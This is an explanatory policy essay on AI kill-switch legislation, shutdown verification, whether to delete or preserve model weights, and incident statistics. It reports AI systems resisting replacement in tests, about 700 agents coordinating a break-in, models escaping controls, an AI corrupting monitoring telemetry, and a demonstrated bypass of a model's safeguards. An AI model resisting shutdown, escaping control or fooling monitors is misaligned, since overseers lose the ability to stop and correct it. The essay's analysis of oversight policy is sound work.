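The draft AI Kill Switch Act requires much more checking than the FTC's order against Everalbum did. After a company confirms that it has complied, Homeland Security must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says officials could do this, but the draft requires them to. The company would still operate the controls, because the bill gives the department no direct access to the company's servers.

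The department could choose any one of these methods, though some provide much stronger evidence than others. Telemetry usually comes from the company's own monitoring software, so a fault in that software, or an AI system that had corrupted it, could mislead both the company and the department. An inspector with a power meter and a list of serial numbers would provide more independent evidence. The draft sets no deadline for the audit and doesn't specify how certain the department must be.

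The mandatory audit also begins only after the company confirms that it has complied. Suppose a company is ordered to stop a model on 1,250 servers and gets confirmation from all but one. It can't honestly report full compliance, so the audit doesn't begin, even though the unconfirmed server is the one that most needs an inspection. The department could still open an investigation and use subpoenas, but it wouldn't have to.

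The fines could encourage the company to confirm too early. Most violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, but the maximum for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day. If the company spent ten days trying to reach the unresponsive server, it could be fined up to $200 million. A company that earned only the qualifying $500 million a year from its system could lose a year of that revenue in 25 days.

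These are maximum fines, and the department would have to consider whether the company had acted in good faith. The draft also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Even so, it would be better to let a company report a third result, like the "indeterminate" verdict in Zhu and Wang's protocol for withdrawing an agent's authority. The company could then list the machines that hadn't responded without claiming success, and inspectors could visit those first.

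The public might never learn what the inspectors found. The department would have to tell Congress why it issued the order, what it ordered and which company was involved, but it wouldn't have to report the result of the audit. Under the draft, nonpublic information submitted by companies is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a shutdown mechanism would help anyone trying to defeat it. The department could publish the audit's result and method without revealing those details.

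By October 19, the U.S. House bill had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans. In late November, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, and says this is possible in the session after the election. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

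The bill's prospects may improve in January. Lieu will become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. A Democratic Congress could still prefer a different AI bill, and a president who rejects limits on AI could veto this one.

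### Other bills and laws

A simpler Senate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The company would decide whether to use the switch, according to *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it by objecting. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators didn't expect any of their AI bills to advance.

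The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, would let the government intervene earlier than Lieu's bill would. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new official would license independent organisations to assess companies' practices, including how the companies respond to risks they detect. Such an assessor could test a wipe procedure before an emergency, when there is time to have a laboratory examine a drive.

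The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July but haven't settled how it would affect state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding certain new duties for AI developers. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. It would have NIST write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. These guidelines would help with confirming a shutdown, because without a list of an organisation's agents, nobody can confirm that it has stopped them all.

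Laws already in force leave much of the shutdown procedure unspecified. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. It also requires organisations using these systems to suspend them if they have reason to suspect certain risks. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may run again. South Korea's law provides for an emergency shutdown, but only at an agency's request. In California, Newsom's September order asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one.

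Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when operation may resume.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Even without a kill-switch law, the US government has already forced a company to switch off leading models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with extra classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5.

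Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. It acted after somebody demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

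Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to this order. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the bypass, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

This was therefore a 19-day withdrawal of access, and Anthropic evidently kept the weights. The two products used the same model, so erasing it would have ended both. Retraining such a model would have taken far longer than adding a classifier.

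Anyone with an account could confirm the model's withdrawal from the public by sending a request and seeing the service refuse it. But an outsider couldn't have checked whether a foreign employee was still using the model inside Anthropic, so the government would have needed the company's login records or an inspector. The directive is unpublished, so the public can't see what proof it required.

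### Keeping the weights or deleting them

Deletion is safer than a stop because, while a copy of the weights exists, somebody can steal it or start it again. A stop that relies on the weights staying unused has to hold indefinitely, through changes of staff, owners and governments. Deletion also has a legal purpose in cases such as Everalbum's, because a company that keeps a model built from misused data still benefits from the misuse.

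Preserving a system's records and weights helps investigators find out what went wrong. The first account of the July break-in at Hugging Face described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Reports in August corrected this and, according to Perez, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. Investigators could hardly have established this if OpenAI had erased every record of the messages. With the weights, researchers can also run the model again under controlled conditions and test why it behaved as it did.

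Preservation also allows people to correct a mistaken order. Under the draft AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide, and if it didn't answer, the company could treat the request as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but winning the appeal would achieve very little if the order had required erasure.

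Officials can order a shutdown on weaker evidence than a deletion because a shutdown is reversible. If they think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, they may reasonably suspend it knowing they can restore it next week, but destroying a model worth billions of dollars would be much harder to justify. If deletion were the only option, they would probably wait for stronger evidence, and a dangerous system would keep running in the meantime.

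In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and the prospect of preservation might make them resist less. An order to erase one of these models would force Anthropic to break that promise, which could make similar promises less credible to later models.

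The choice changes what a verifier has to prove.

| What happens to the weights | What the verifier can check | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The company deletes every known copy | Erasure on the listed machines | An unknown copy is running elsewhere |
| A third party holds one encrypted copy, and the company deletes the rest | The stored file's hash, the seal on the storage, and erasure on the other listed machines | Somebody breaks the seal, or an unknown copy exists |
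| The company keeps its copies and promises not to run them | The hashes, and whether the known servers are idle | The company, or an intruder, restarts the model |

The second arrangement seems best for most emergencies. It is much easier to confirm that one particular copy is intact than to confirm that no other copy exists. To make the system harder to restart, the company and the government could each hold part of the decryption key, so that neither could open the file alone. A court or regulator could later order both to destroy their parts. A verifier would still need evidence that the company had wiped its working copies.

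Even a sealed copy of some systems may be too dangerous to keep. If a model has repeatedly escaped its controls and researchers have learned what they need from it, its remaining research value may not justify the risk of theft. The decision to delete the copy should wait until the emergency is over, investigators have copied the logs, and the company has had a chance to appeal.

### How often anybody stops a harmful system

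Perez looked at about 1,400 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nobody did, whether anything could have. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis.

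The reason nobody intervened varied with the kind of harm. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, mostly somebody had a practical way to intervene but no clear legal authority to use it. In cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous systems, the technical ability was mostly missing. A law such as the AI Kill Switch Act addresses both gaps for the few companies it covers, because it requires technical capabilities and creates a power to order their use.

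Stops were more common when systems were more autonomous, perhaps because such systems more often give people something to interrupt. A robot that has gone wrong may keep moving for minutes, while a fake image can do its harm after the program that made it has finished. This pattern doesn't contradict the finding about missing technical ability, which concerns only the incidents that nobody stopped.

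The 80% figure is not the chance that a stop mechanism fails, because the database collects reports of harm and so will tend to miss systems that were stopped before they caused any. The two coding models may also make the same mistakes, since models from different laboratories learn from much of the same text. The figure covers stops, which are much easier to establish from a news report than erasure.

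### The case against kill-switch laws

Senator Paul objected that lawmakers don't understand the technology well enough to impose a broad requirement. He worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this because another study could delay action further, A News reports.

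Lieu's bill partly addresses Paul's concern because its high thresholds would exclude a small medical company. But if a hospital's software depended on a covered model, shutting down the model would disrupt the hospital too. Under the draft, Homeland Security would consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup or an earlier version. That is sensible, but it works only if somebody has kept the backup ready.

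Another objection is that the government already has enough power, since it got Anthropic's models withdrawn in June. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, replies that officials had to improvise with a trade law that wasn't designed for AI emergencies and had no defined thresholds or intermediate steps. He wants them to restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. His reply is persuasive on procedure, because the June order affected every user although the government had named only foreign nationals.

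It is unclear whether Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would have applied to either of the incidents he uses to justify it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June suspension and the Hugging Face break-in. The suspension involved a demonstrated way around a model's safeguards, which is hard to fit into the draft's list of covered incidents. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, but the draft covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such an incident. The sponsors could remove most of the doubt by covering any test in which a system reaches a computer outside the test.

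Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a system sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty lies in deciding who may stop it, what evidence they need and who answers for a mistake. He gives the example of a man caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

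AI agents are harder to shut down, because stopping one in one place may leave its work running elsewhere and the system may resist. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agentic system at every site where someone could halt it, with backup measures in case a stop fails. He also proposes emergency powers over the infrastructure the system runs on and enforceable access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. These measures would be more useful than a single switch, but cloud companies, developers and regulators would have to agree beforehand on who acts first.

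The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but the poll is not evidence that the mechanism would work. Lieu also compares his proposal to the remote erase function on an iPhone. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because an employer can receive an acknowledgement of an erase command before the phone has erased anything.
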